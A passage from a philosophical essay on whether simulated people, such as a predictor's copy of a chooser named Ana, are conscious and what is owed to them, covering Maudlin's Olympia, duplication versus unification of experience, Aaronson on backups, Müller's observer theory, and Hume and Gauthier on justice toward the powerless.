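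They think that, given their argument, the sceptic must say what the simulation lacks. One serious candidate comes from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive, with a metabolism and a body that maintains itself. Another comes from integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on the causal power that a system's physical parts have over one another. Its defenders argue that an ordinary computer could perfectly reproduce a system's functions without reproducing its experience. Kanai and Ma answer that treating the hardware components as the relevant parts is an outsider's choice, because a program may have its own organisation on a larger scale. But under the theory a system is conscious on only one scale, and they concede that a good deal depends on whether this is true. They have no rule of their own for choosing the scale,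 and they say an ordinary computer "may or may not" meet their conditions.

Functionalists also bear some of the burden of proof. Every being we know to be conscious is alive, and nobody has explained why organisation alone should be enough for consciousness. The predictor therefore has no good reason to be sure either way about whether his simulation is somebody.

### Does he need a copy to predict her?

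Aaronson uses his letter-counting player to argue that the predictor must run a copy of her, and he calls predicting her choice "you-complete". He borrows "complete" from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. Here the class is everything one might want to predict about the player.

In the comments on his post, a reader named Wolfgang objected that the predictor needs to forecast only the choice of boxes, which might require only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the choice could depend on any inner feeling, so the predictor has to get all of those feelings right. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited minds, can base a choice on any part of their experience they like. Aaronson then argued more carefully that the predictor must be able to foresee whatever the choice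 might be sensitive to, and must therefore create another instance of the person at least at the moment of choosing.

This version allows simple prediction in more cases than Aaronson suggests, because most people's choices depend on only a few things. If Ana made up her mind at breakfast and never wavers, the predictor can ignore her childhood. Wolfgang added that if Aaronson's argument for one-boxing became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether the player had heard of it and agreed.

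Part of Aaronson's conclusion is also true by definition, since he defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A lookup table of everything Ana would do in every circumstance would then be Ana, although Kanai and Ma's conditions exclude it. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) offers a related idea that doesn't define a person this way. A process has "computational sourcehood" if, typically, one can reproduce its outputs only by simulating it almost exactly, step by step, however much time one has. Perhaps human choices are like this, but that is an empirical question, and "typically" allows for some choices that can be predicted without such a simulation.

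The predictor has several easier methods than simulating Ana. He could give her a questionnaire and look up what people with similar answers did. If nine in ten of them took one box, he could predict that she will too and be right about nine times in ten. He could also ask a friend who has known her for twenty years. If Ana were a program whose code he could read, he might prove what she would choose without running her. We can tell that 4,837 × 2,915 ends in a 5 without multiplying it out. Similarly, if a program's last line makes it answer "one box" whatever the earlier lines computed, he can predict its answer without running them. No general method can prove what every program will answer, but the predictor needs a proof about only one. For a program as complex as a brain, the shortest proof might be a list of every step the program takes, and it is unclear whether checking that list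 would differ in any important way from running her.

So a predictor can have a good record without copying anyone, though a perfect record against people who count letters and try to defy prediction probably requires a copy or something close to one. If the predictor uses only the questionnaire, there is no simulated Ana for him to deceive or delete, and his only obligations are to real people like the original Ana, whose privacy he may have invaded.

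### A test that may be wrong in only one direction

Some models between the questionnaire and the full copy could be detailed enough to be somebody, even if they are not Ana. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), which discusses AI systems that try to predict the people around them. The most accurate model of a person has to account for why that person talks about having experiences. A very detailed model of Yudkowsky might not be him, but if asked, it would say that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to be conscious, for much the same reason that he does. An AI system might go through trillions of such models, discarding each one when its predictions failed.

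Yudkowsky wanted a way to rule out models that are themselves people before anyone ran them. A "nonperson predicate" is a test that returns 1 for every person and either 1 or 0 for anything else. Any computation that scores 0 is therefore not a person, and an AI would be allowed to run only those computations.

Devising such a test is easier than defining personhood, because a definition has to sort every case correctly. A mushroom picker who eats only chanterelles doesn't need to know which other mushrooms are poisonous. Similarly, the test can fail to clear any number of harmless programs, as long as the features it checks for are enough to show that the programs it does clear are not people. Several tests can also be used together, since a 0 from any one of them is enough to clear a program. The formula behind the predictor's questionnaire would presumably pass. The simulation of Ana would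 not, so the predictor would have to avoid running it even if it was mindless.

It is hard to find a test that is both safe and useful. A test that flags every program as a possible person would never wrongly clear a person, but it would be useless because it would clear nothing. A useful test has to clear programs that predict people well, and those are the programs most likely to be people. Yudkowsky said he had no nontrivial test to offer. He also suspected that, in practice, nobody can resolve only half of their confusion about consciousness.

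Arbital, an online reference site, describes further problems with the test. Approving all simulations of gravity would be unsafe, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer that is running a person. If the test blocked the most direct way of modelling humans, the next best way might well produce a conscious model too. A commenter there, Bogdan Butnaru, pointed out that a test complicated enough to analyse such programs might itself create a person while analysing them.

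Yudkowsky's test also protects only persons, and many moral patients are not persons. One of his readers said he cared about a dog less than about a human but more than about a fly. A test that allowed everything short of a person could allow a simulated dog in pain. A test that protected all moral patients would have to block many more programs.

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the harm that such a test would prevent, which is moral harm that an AI system does through its own internal processes, for example because they contain suffering conscious beings. Arbital lists several ways it might happen besides detailed models of humans. A system might simulate alien civilisations, or its own possible successors, in enough detail to make them conscious. Some of its components might become self-aware because that was the most efficient design. The number of beings involved could be enormous,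 because a system might consider many versions of each living person, and even routine tasks can involve modelling minds. For example, following the instructions for a toaster oven is easier if the system works out what the person who wrote them meant.

An efficient system might avoid simulating particular people by working with probabilities over many possible Anas, without computing any one of them in full. Arbital replies that the parts it did compute might still be detailed enough to be conscious. Nobody knows how much abstraction would prevent this. Asking a powerful AI to find out would also be risky, because it might simulate people thinking about the question.

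### Characters

People also model one another without computers. *Mental Models Of People Can Be People*, an online essay by a former fiction writer, concludes that detailed characters can be moral patients and that people should stop creating them. The writer would settle a character's personality, beliefs and mood, ask what this person would do next, and wait for the answer to come. The essay finds no essential feature that human beings have and such characters lack. The characters have something like emotions and beliefs, and they can hold long, coherent conversations. They have few sensations, because the writer usually just knows that they are eating and doesn't imagine the taste, but a human being without any senses would still be a person. They skip from scene to scene, but so might a simulated human whose simulator left out an afternoon.

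A weakness of this argument is that it removes only one feature at a time from a human being, while a character may lack most of these features at once.

One reader objected more convincingly that imagining a character takes up the writer's own mind. When a novelist imagines that her heroine is afraid, the novelist is the one who feels the fear, and she can attend to little else while she does, so there is only one stream of experience. We would expect a second mind to sometimes mishear, get distracted or refuse to talk, and to have changed after a week alone. The reader's characters do none of this and pick up exactly where they left off. The reader compares the novelist to a robot that can run only one mind at a time and carries ten others on drives in its backpack, and is inclined to count one person there rather than eleven.

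The writer replies that an AI system might simulate a human being inside its own main process, and that this human would still be somebody. The writer adds that a person with a vastly enlarged memory could work through a simulation of someone else, molecule by molecule, without feeling anything the simulated person felt. The reader grants that one mind could contain another in this way but doubts that a human brain has room to do it, which seems right. The writer's examples show that a character could be a separate person, but they give little reason to think that a novelist's characters are. Kanai and Ma's conditions suggest the same conclusion. If a novelist makes her heroine sad, the rest of the scene changes because the novelist knows what sadness does to people, and the heroine probably has no states of her own that could produce the change.

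Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also play characters, and philosophers have begun to ask whether any of these characters is a real individual. One reason for doubt is that several models, or different parts of one model, may produce the replies of what looks like one character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that such characters can still have minds and psychological continuity, as entities that exist within a shared conversation. It deliberately sets aside whether they are conscious. Continuity matters if the character is a real individual, but it is not evidence that the character feels anything. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that people who look only for sentience could miss the strongest grounds for AI systems' moral standing, if those systems share the higher capacities that supposedly give human beings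 a special dignity. By contrast, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) says that current AI systems are moral patients only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some way that is not obvious.

### Digital twins

Engineers call a computer model a "digital twin" if they keep it up to date with data from a real thing, such as a heart. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, discuss models of a particular person's mind. In one of their imagined cases, a clinic treating a man named Diego for depression builds a twin from his therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use, and tests possible treatments on it before changing his care. In another, a designer named Maya has a twin that answers her email and attends meetings for her, and it commits her to deadlines she would have questioned.

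They worry about Diego and Maya. Diego may say that involving his family would harm him while the twin predicts that it would help, and an insurer might later use the twin to judge whether he will keep to his treatment. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a twin as a representation of a person, not the person, and say its ethical significance does not depend on sentience. This approach is reasonable for systems that, like the predictor's questionnaire, base their predictions on records. The duties they describe concern the twin but are owed to the person it represents.

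Someone who built a twin by simulating Diego's brain would need more than Diego's consent, because that consent would cover only what happens to Diego. The clinic wants to know whether a blunt message about avoidance would motivate him or deepen his shame. If the twin could feel shame and the message did deepen it, the clinic's test would make the twin ashamed.

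## Does a replay or an exact copy still count?

When the predictor replays Ana's ten minutes a week later, her choice is wholly idle, because the original already has her winnings and nobody reads the output. Whether he wrongs anyone depends partly on how he does it. He might do a rerun, starting the same program from the same state with the same inputs, so that the computer works out every step again. Or he might do a playback, in which he stores every state the computer passed through the first time and loads them one after another, as a projector shows the frames of a film.

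The rerun and the playback go through the same sequence of states. But in the rerun each of Ana's thoughts helps to produce the next, while in the playback they are all read from the disk. Like the film of Ana that Kanai and Ma's conditions exclude, the playback would have continued unchanged even if the predictor had dimmed the simulated light. But he doesn't dim it, and it seems strange that something he never does could help determine whether anyone is in pain.

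### Why it matters what a machine would have done

A calculator whose display is stuck at 4 shows the right answer to 2 + 2, but it isn't adding, because it would also show 4 for 3 + 5. A working calculator adds even if its owner only ever enters 2 + 2, because it would have shown 8 for 3 + 5. Computer scientists describe this difference with a machine table, which lists what a machine would do in each internal state for each symbol it might read. A single run uses only some of the entries, but the whole table determines which program the machine is running.

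Without some such requirement, even the rock in Putnam's example would count as running Ana. The obvious reply to Putnam is that the rock would not have responded correctly to other inputs. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that facts about what would have happened cannot make the difference, and concludes that nobody can explain feelings in functional terms.

### Klara and Olympia

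An imaginary machine in Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) brings out why one might doubt that counterfactuals can make the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing. Maudlin argues that the following claims cannot all be true:

1. There is a program such that any machine that runs it on the right data has a certain experience, say a toothache.
2. A machine that performs no computation, or only a trivial one, has no experiences.
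3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity in it during that period.

A computationalist, who thinks that experience comes from running the right program, must accept the first claim and will want to accept the second. The third, which Maudlin calls the supervenience thesis, fits the fact that stimulating part of a brain can produce a pain at that moment. It also implies that placing an inert object near a brain, without affecting the brain, cannot start or stop a headache.

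Maudlin begins with Klara, a machine that runs the toothache program. Klara could be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each storing a 1 if full and a 0 if empty. Klara goes from trough to trough, checks for water, and fills or empties each one as the program requires.

We can work out beforehand which troughs Klara will visit, and in what order, during the run that produces the toothache. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in that order. Where Klara would have to return to a trough, he adds another at the later position and connects the two with a pipe, so their water levels always match. Klara now moves along the row from left to right.

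A much simpler device could put the troughs through exactly the same changes. An arm travels along the row with a hose, fills the troughs that Klara would have filled and knocks open the drains of those that Klara would have emptied. But the arm never checks for water and, like the stuck calculator, would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained. A computationalist should therefore deny that this device has a toothache.

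Maudlin then adds equipment that would take over if the troughs held anything unexpected. Each trough gets a float and a complete copy of Klara, set to the state Klara would have reached by that step and frozen by a block of wood between its gears. A chain connects the float to the block. If a trough is full when it should be empty, or the reverse, the float moves as the arm arrives and the chain pulls out the block. That copy then carries on and the arm stops.

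The whole apparatus is called Olympia. It would respond correctly to any arrangement of water, so it has Klara's machine table and is running the toothache program. By the first claim, it has a toothache. But on this run every trough holds what it should, so no float moves, no chain tightens and all the copies of Klara stand still. Apart from the latches that release the floats, only the arm moves. The arm alone has no toothache, and machinery that never moves adds no activity, so by the supervenience thesis Olympia has no toothache either.

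Small changes make the problem worse. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of every frozen copy. Any copy that started would then jam, so Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other arrangements of water. A computationalist has to say that the metal removes the toothache, although it touches nothing. Or suppose the chains slowly rust over many runs until, one day, they would snap if anything pulled them. Nothing does, but the computationalist has to say that Olympia has no toothache from that day on.

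A computationalist might answer that a difference in what would have happened is a difference in physical activity. Maudlin replies that if someone removes a pin from a pinball machine, and the ball never comes near that pin's position, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, even though the removal changes where it would have gone after some other launches.

### What the argument implies for replays

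The predictor could build something like Olympia from ordinary computers. He plays back the stored states of Ana's ten minutes, and a circuit compares each input with the recorded one. If they differed, a standby computer would start running Ana's program from that point. They always match, so the standby computer never starts. A computationalist has to say that the arrangement is running Ana's program, and that it would stop running it if somebody unplugged the standby computer.

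Maudlin gives up the first claim. He concludes that a conscious system must do more than run the right program, because its parts must also act on one another in the right way while the experience lasts. A brain made of silicon or water pipes might still be conscious, and so might the Ana in the rerun. The computer repeats the physical activity of the prediction run, so by the supervenience thesis it supports the same experience, if the first run supported any. That activity does not include the state of the original's bank account. Anyone who grants that Ana was conscious the first time therefore cannot deny that she is conscious the second time merely because her choice now has no effect.

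A computationalist could instead abandon the supervenience thesis and accept that idle machinery matters to consciousness. Maudlin thinks this would conflict with what we know about brains. Suppose two recordings of someone's brain match neuron for neuron, but between them a surgeon cut a connection that the brain didn't use on either occasion. We would infer that the person had the same experience both times, but the computationalist would have to allow that the person might have been conscious only the first time. This view would also have strange moral results, since a simulator could spare someone pain by unplugging an idle machine.

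Some philosophers think a computationalist can avoid both options. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing something and actually computing it. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, notes that Maudlin's argument, unlike Putnam's, does not assume that any sufficiently complex object can run any program. According to Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006), Klein has also proposed that what a system computes depends on the dispositions of its parts. Bostrom takes this to mean that a computer carries out a program only if the relevant dispositions come into play during the run. If a chance device disables a component and happens to produce the correct output anyway, the computer has only mimicked the program.

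This suggests a reasonable rule for replays, that what would have happened matters only where it reflects how the working parts are actually operating. In a rerun, each component responds to its input as it did before, so its dispositions are in use. They are not in use during a playback, and the standby computer's dispositions remain unused whether or not anyone unplugs it.

In an online exchange with Brent Meeker, Stathis Papaioannou remarks that Maudlin's paper is also consistent with three more radical views. Consciousness may occur in a recording, it may occur in any physical activity, or it may depend on no physical activity at all. On the first view, the playback of Ana is conscious, and on the second, so is Putnam's rock. Bruno Marchal (2009) prefers the third, and if he is right, the predictor did not create any experience even in the first run. Meeker objects that Maudlin assumes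 classical physics, whereas in a quantum world whatever would have happened does happen with some probability. Olympia's frozen gears would then have a minute chance of moving, but it is hard to see how that chance could sustain a conscious experience.

| What experience requires | Rerun | Playback | Playback with a standby computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that act on one another in the right way | Conscious if the first run was | Not conscious | Not conscious |
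| A machine that would have responded correctly to other inputs | Conscious if the first run was | Not conscious | Conscious if the first run was |
| Only the right sequence of states | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Something that no computer has | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

### One experience or two?

Even if the rerun is conscious, it might not add any experience to the world. Bostrom considers two brains in exactly the same physical state, each of which would be conscious if it existed alone. On the view he calls "Duplication," there are two experiences that feel exactly alike, while on "Unification" there is only one experience, with two physical bases. He sets aside whether there are one or two persons.

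The choice between these views can make a large moral difference. Suppose a simulated man spends 10 hours in pain, and the simulator then reruns those hours 1,000 times. The reruns add 10,000 hours of pain on the duplication view but none on the unification view, which holds that his pain in each rerun is the same experience he had in the first run.

Someone who thinks that replays are not conscious will also say that they add nothing, because they contain no pain. On the unification view, the pain in a rerun is real but not additional, so if two identical runs are going on at once, only stopping both would bring relief. The views also differ when the simulator makes changes. If he gives the man's room different wallpaper in every rerun, someone who accepts unification has to count each rerun as a new experience, because it is no longer exactly the same. Someone who thinks playbacks are mindless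 will say that there is still no pain in a playback, even if the simulator recolours the wallpaper.

Bostrom defends duplication, the view that two identical brain states produce two experiences. He finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain state happened to exist elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks it may well be, then chance processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If identical brain states shared a single experience, as the unification view holds, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist whatever anyone did.

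Marchal (2008) calls this argument "wishful thinking". He thinks ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories would still be rarer than others. He is right that an unwelcome moral consequence does not by itself refute a theory of experience. But Bostrom also points out that if unification were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop two minutes later, when it entered one that did. Unification would also undermine scientific evidence. If the background radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, most observers in a vast universe will measure 2.7 and a few will mistakenly measure 3.1. We rely on the mistaken measurements being rarer, but they would not be rarer if identical experiences counted only once.

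Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of unification Bostrom found. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines that you lie unconscious next to your duplicate while someone swaps your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that the same person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that this does not count against duplication, because there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we call yours at the end.

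### When does one run become two?

Bostrom also asks when a copy comes into existence. He imagines slicing a conscious computer in half lengthwise. In each copper wire, he pictures a lengthwise plane that no current crosses, then slides a thin insulating sheet into that plane, and finally moves the two halves apart. Once he has done this to every component, two computers are running the same program, and he can adjust the power so that each has the same voltage and current as the original.

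He concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation is added, because picturing a plane between the halves changes nothing, and the halves are already independent before he moves them apart. Without the insulation, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around it through the lower half. With the insulation in place, each half would respond separately.

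But no current was crossing the plane, so the insulation is as inert as the metal between Olympia's gears. If Maudlin is right that objects which affect nothing cannot change a system's experience, it is hard to see how the sheet could double the pain. One could say that the thick wire carried two experiences all along, but then there seems to be no reason to stop at two, since we can imagine any number of planes dividing the wire. Or one could accept unification and say that there is still only one experience even when the halves are a mile apart. Anyone who accepts both Maudlin's argument and duplication needs another explanation of how one run becomes two.

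In *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019), the physicist Adrian Kent uses the same difficulty to make unification more plausible. If nobody can say whether an ordinary computer is one instance of a program or several thin ones, perhaps the number of instances makes no difference to experience. Kent doubts that this could be true of simultaneous runs but not of a run and its replay a week later. A small shift in place or time can determine whether light from one run could reach the other, and it would be surprising if that turned one experience into two.

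Bostrom goes further and allows for fractions of an experience. Suppose each component of a computer gives the right output with a probability of 99%, and on one lucky run they all do. The computer has arguably carried out the program. If the components had been purely random and had produced the same outputs by chance, it would not have done so. Bostrom sees no plausible place for a sharp break between these extremes, so he suggests that a run could contain, say, 0.85 of an experience. The pain would feel just as bad to whoever had it. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two people suffer equally.

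A simulator who is unsure whether reruns count has a reason to be careful. If he thinks there is only a 1% chance that the 1,000 painful reruns are conscious and that their pain adds up, the expected extra pain is 100 hours, ten times as much as in the first run.

### A hundred copies of the world

Some people who reject unification still feel that extra copies matter less. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines a being called Omega telling you that you live in a simulation and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different places. The copies never communicate but always stay in step. The organisation running them is almost out of money, and Omega lets you choose between two options. The organisation can shut down 99 copies and keep the last one going until the end of the universe, or it can take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a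 99% chance of losing them all.

On average one copy survives either way, so someone who gives every copy full value should be indifferent. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain, and guesses that most people would agree. His intuition, which he calls "identical copy immortality," is that losing the other copies is not much of a loss as long as one lives on. He recognizes that this conflicts with utilitarianism, which values each individual separately and adds up the results. He also recognizes that if other copies of us exist in other branches of quantum reality, the same intuition seems to imply that we should hardly mind dying, and he has no theory of why it doesn't extend that far.

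One reader suggested that people simply dislike risk. Another replied that people avoid gambling with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. Explaining the choice this way therefore assumes that the first copy is worth more than the hundredth, which is what needs explaining. A third reader found indifference more reasonable if someone else were certain to keep another 50 copies running. If he is right, people prefer the first option mainly because they want their world to go on at all, and one copy is enough for that.

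Extra copies are harder to dismiss when they contain pain. Suppose each of the 100 simulations contains a man in agony, and someone offers to shut down 99 of them. If extra copies counted for nothing, shutting them down would be pointless. That is much harder to believe than that 99 extra copies of a happy world add little, because our objection to agony is not that it might end.

### Is a repeated life worth less?

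In Kent's thought experiment, Alice, Bob and several others are 21 and terminally ill. There is just time to scan their brains, and we can then let them live out happy lives as simulated beings. Their computers are sealed, nobody watches, and nothing inside affects the outside world. The random numbers come from a list prepared in advance, so repeated runs are exactly alike. If it seems wrong to give Alice imaginary friends, we can simulate a whole community of real ones. We have to choose between simulating *N* different people and running the same simulation of Alice *N* times, either at the same time or one after another.

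Kent sees no reason to prefer simultaneous runs to successive ones, but he thinks it may matter whether the lives differ. "Replication inferiority" is the view that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than the lives of *N* different people. "Replication futility" is the stronger view that they are worth no more than one run. Someone can accept replication futility without accepting unification if they think each run contains a separate experience but repeating an experience adds no value.

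If every life had the same value, running a simulation of Alice *N* times would be worth as much as running *N* different lives, and we should run Alice repeatedly because one scan takes fewer resources than many. Kent finds it hard to believe that creating a universe with a billion identical Alices would be as good as creating one with a billion different people. He also thinks it might be unfair to give Alice *N* lives and the others none. He would be grateful if someone promised him an extra year of life in a simulation, but little more grateful if the same year would run many times.

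Kent does not think the value could depend on the runs being perfectly identical. If a second identical life adds nothing, a life that differs only in the momentary shade of one spot of colour can hardly add much. But once similarity reduces value, it is hard to say how different two lives must be to count fully. Kent asks whether the lives of two worker ants, or two sheep, are different enough. He thinks people alive today may differ so much that the issue doesn't arise for them, and warns that arguments to the contrary could be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise groups that somebody dislikes.

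Kent's intuitions are about which lives to create, and they do not show that a repeated person has less moral standing once she exists. They also depend on the lives being good. A second copy of a good life may seem to add little because we value variety, but a torture is no less bad because it repeats an earlier one. One can therefore accept replication futility for Alice and still count all 10,000 hours for the man in pain.

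A simulator who wants to treat someone in a rerun well also has few options. If he comforts the person or reduces their pain, the run diverges from the first and is no longer a replay. He can decide only whether to start the rerun and whether to let it continue.

### Aaronson on backups

Deleting an exact copy raises a separate question from hurting one. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) suggests that beings others can copy, rewind and predict might differ morally from beings they can't. Aaronson explores the idea, without claiming it is true, that human brains depend on microscopic quantum details that nobody could learn without destroying them. Quantum mechanics does rule out exactly copying an unknown quantum state. If the idea is right, nobody can back up a person the way they could back up a program on an ordinary computer, or fully predict what she will do,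 even by assigning reliable probabilities.

Aaronson raises an objection to his own project by asking whether he would shoot a robot that was pleading for its life, in a future with trillions of simulated people, just because it lacked this special unpredictability. He answers with a principle that applies to everybody. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. He considers it worse the more valuable they are, the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace. Deleting the last copy of a simulated person would therefore be murder, but if another copy exists, it is at worst like damage to property, because someone can restore her.

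The principle can be applied without knowing whether a simulated person is conscious, which is both an advantage and its main weakness. If a simulator tortures a man for an hour, deletes him and restores him from a copy made just before the torture, the simulator has destroyed almost nothing except an hour of terrible memories. If the simulator saves those memories too, nothing has been destroyed. The objection to the torture has to come from what it was like for the man. Aaronson offers the principle as an account of destruction, so he could add a separate principle against cruelty, but he would then have to face the questions about consciousness that he hoped to avoid.

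Aaronson says deleting the last copy is wrong because it deprives the rest of society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. That makes the duty a duty to society. This explanation gives no reason not to kill a hermit whose thoughts would never have reached anyone, and little reason not to kill a newborn baby, who has not taken long to create. Aaronson could reply that the loss counts even if nobody would have benefited, but that still leaves out the loss to the hermit.

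Suppose a machine secretly scans you tonight, in enough detail to make a perfect replacement. If Aaronson's principle were the whole truth, murdering you tomorrow would be something like damaging property, apart from the loss of one morning's memories. You might well object that you would still be dead. Someone who thinks survival consists only in psychological continuity could deny this, so the objection depends on a disputed view of personal identity. One could also hold that a backup makes a killing less bad without making it trivial.

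The original Ana has nearly all of the simulated Ana's memories and habits, so on Aaronson's principle, deleting the simulated Ana destroys little more than ten minutes of thought. If the predictor keeps a full recording, those ten minutes are preserved too.

### Müller on closed simulations

In the physicist Markus Müller's theory, the number of copies doesn't matter. *Law without law* (Müller 2019) starts with what an observer should expect to see next and does not assume an external world. In the simplest version, an observer's state is a string of 0s and 1s that contains her memories and present observations. Every such string counts as a possible state of some observer.

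The current string alone determines the chances of what comes next. Roughly, each computer program that could generate the string gets a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, where *n* is its length in bits, and the chance of a particular next bit is the share of the total weight held by programs that produce it. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. Observers should expect futures that simple rules would generate, and Müller proves that in the long run they will seem to live in a world with simple laws.

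He applies this to a man named Bob, who lives on a planet in a universe so vast that random fluctuations have produced 10<sup>90</sup> momentary brains in exactly the same state as his. If Bob counted copies, he would expect his world to dissolve into chaos at any moment. Müller says counting is irrelevant, because the weights depend only on Bob's state. By the same reasoning, 1,000 reruns would not change what the simulated Ana should expect.

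It seems to follow that someone who runs a simulation without outside interference displays a world rather than creating it. The inhabitants' states are possible observer states whether or not a computer ever runs them, and their chances would be the same if nobody had built the computer. According to *Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki, 2026), Müller argues that shutting down a simulation does not in general end its inhabitants' existence from their own point of view.

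What outsiders observe can also differ from what an inhabitant experiences. Suppose Alice watches Bob. The laws of her world give the probabilities of what she will see him do, and Müller's theory gives the probabilities of what Bob will experience. If the two are very different, Müller calls the Bob she sees a "probabilistic zombie" for her. He expects this when the shortest description of Bob's state is much shorter than a description of the laws of Alice's world and Bob's location in it. The term has little to do with Chalmers's unconscious zombies, because Müller's theory is about probabilities and doesn't address consciousness.

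Müller discusses a case in which Alice and Bob see a meteorite that has a 99% chance of killing Bob. Alice should expect to see him die. But in the simplest version of Müller's theory, Bob himself must go on to some further state, so the future in which he dies is irrelevant to him. Müller thinks this is probably an artefact of that version, in which strings can only grow and observers can never forget anything. But if the theory made it harmless to delete a simulated woman, it would apparently also make it harmless to push Bob under the meteorite, and few people would accept that.

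Sienicki cautions that a law about which states are likely to follow others does not assign moral status, rights or welfare to anyone. He warns against inferring that ending a simulation is harmless because its inhabitants may in some sense continue, and against assuming that identical states must have the same moral status in every context. Both conclusions need further premises about consciousness, identity and welfare. For example, to excuse a painful rerun, a simulator would have to add that he is responsible only for experiences that his actions made possible. On Müller's theory, that premise would also excuse him for hurting his neighbour, because the neighbour's pain is a possible state of an observer whether or not he causes it.

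## Can we owe anything to those who can give nothing back?

Suppose the predictor accepts that the simulated Ana is conscious and thinks and feels just as the original does. He might still deny that he owes her anything, because he could hold that justice is an arrangement among people who can help or hurt one another, and she can do neither to him unless he lets her. Philosophers have defended views like this for centuries, usually about beings much more familiar than simulated people.

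### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argued that justice exists only because it is useful. If nature supplied everyone with everything they could want, nobody would need rules about property. He imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us, or even make us feel their resentment, however badly we treat them. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us and the creatures could have no rights or property.

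The difference matters even if the simulator is kind. Suppose the predictor promises the simulated Ana an extra hour for explaining her reasoning to him, then deletes her on schedule after she does. Hume explained the duty to keep promises by its usefulness, much as he explained property, so he would have to call this unkind rather than unjust and say that Ana had no right to the hour.

Hume also remarked that Europeans were so much stronger than the native peoples of America that they were tempted to imagine they owed them no justice, and treated them without justice or even humanity. People with power are poor judges of who is too weak to have rights, and once they decide that justice does not apply, they may not stay gentle for long.

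In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls followed Hume in describing the "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make justice possible and necessary. Resources must be too scarce to satisfy everybody, but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down. People's concern for others must be limited. They must also be similar enough in strength and intelligence that nobody can dominate the rest. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, explains that even the strongest person must have something to fear from the weakest. Someone running a simulation can pause the people in it, so he has little to fear from them.

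### Morality as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from mutual advantage, an approach called contractarianism that goes back to Hobbes. He starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, they get longer sentences than if both stay silent. Gauthier argues that a rational prisoner will commit to silence if he has good reason to think the other has done the same. In his view, moral principles are commitments of this kind, which leave everyone better off. As Margaret Moore explains, self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so if Gauthier is right, it is easy to say why anyone should obey moral rules.

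It is also easy to see why the simulated Ana would be left out:

1. A rational person accepts a restraint only if he does better overall by accepting it.
2. Restraint towards a particular person pays only if she would otherwise harm him or withhold something he wants.
3. The simulated Ana can't harm the predictor, and she can't withhold the prediction. If she refuses to choose, he learns that the original would refuse too. If she somehow spoils the run, he can start again from the same scan.
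4. So the predictor gains nothing by restraining himself, and the bargain does not include her.

She does give him something valuable, since he wants to know what the original will choose. But he can take it without her agreement, so she can't bargain with it.

This theory excludes people because they lack power over the simulator, and someone can lack that power even if her choices affect her own fate. The inhabitants of a sealed simulation shape their own lives and can reward or punish one another, so they have reason to practise justice among themselves, but they have nothing to offer the person who started the program. Someone whose fate is fixed can also have power over the simulator. Suppose he needs a simulated engineer to design a bridge and can't tell a sound design from one that will collapse. He will delete her on Friday whatever she does, but until then he has a reason to keep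 her happy.

The simulator decides how much power the people inside the simulation will have, so he can avoid obligations of justice by designing it carefully. Gauthier has a rule against improving one's own position by making others worse off before the bargaining begins. But the rule covers only how people treat those they want to cooperate with, and the predictor doesn't want to cooperate with Ana. Gauthier accepts that a morality tied to mutual benefit leaves out animals and people born with severe disabilities. Anyone who can't accept that has a reason to doubt the theory, whatever they think about simulations.

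### People who are not born yet

Future generations are the closest case that philosophers have worked out in detail. We can ruin their soil, but they can do nothing to us. Hubin quotes Joseph Addison, who joked in 1714 that people keep working for posterity's benefit and he would like to see posterity return the favour.

Gauthier replies that generations do not come and go in blocks. Mutually beneficial cooperation directly involves people whose lives overlap, but everyone deals with both older and younger people, so it also indirectly links people who never meet. In an example from Arrhenius's *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999), your future nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Your daughter knows this, so unless you set the money aside for him, she will save for her own care and spend nothing on yours. If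 your care would cost you more than £10,000, you have a selfish reason to provide for your nephew, even if you will die before he is born.

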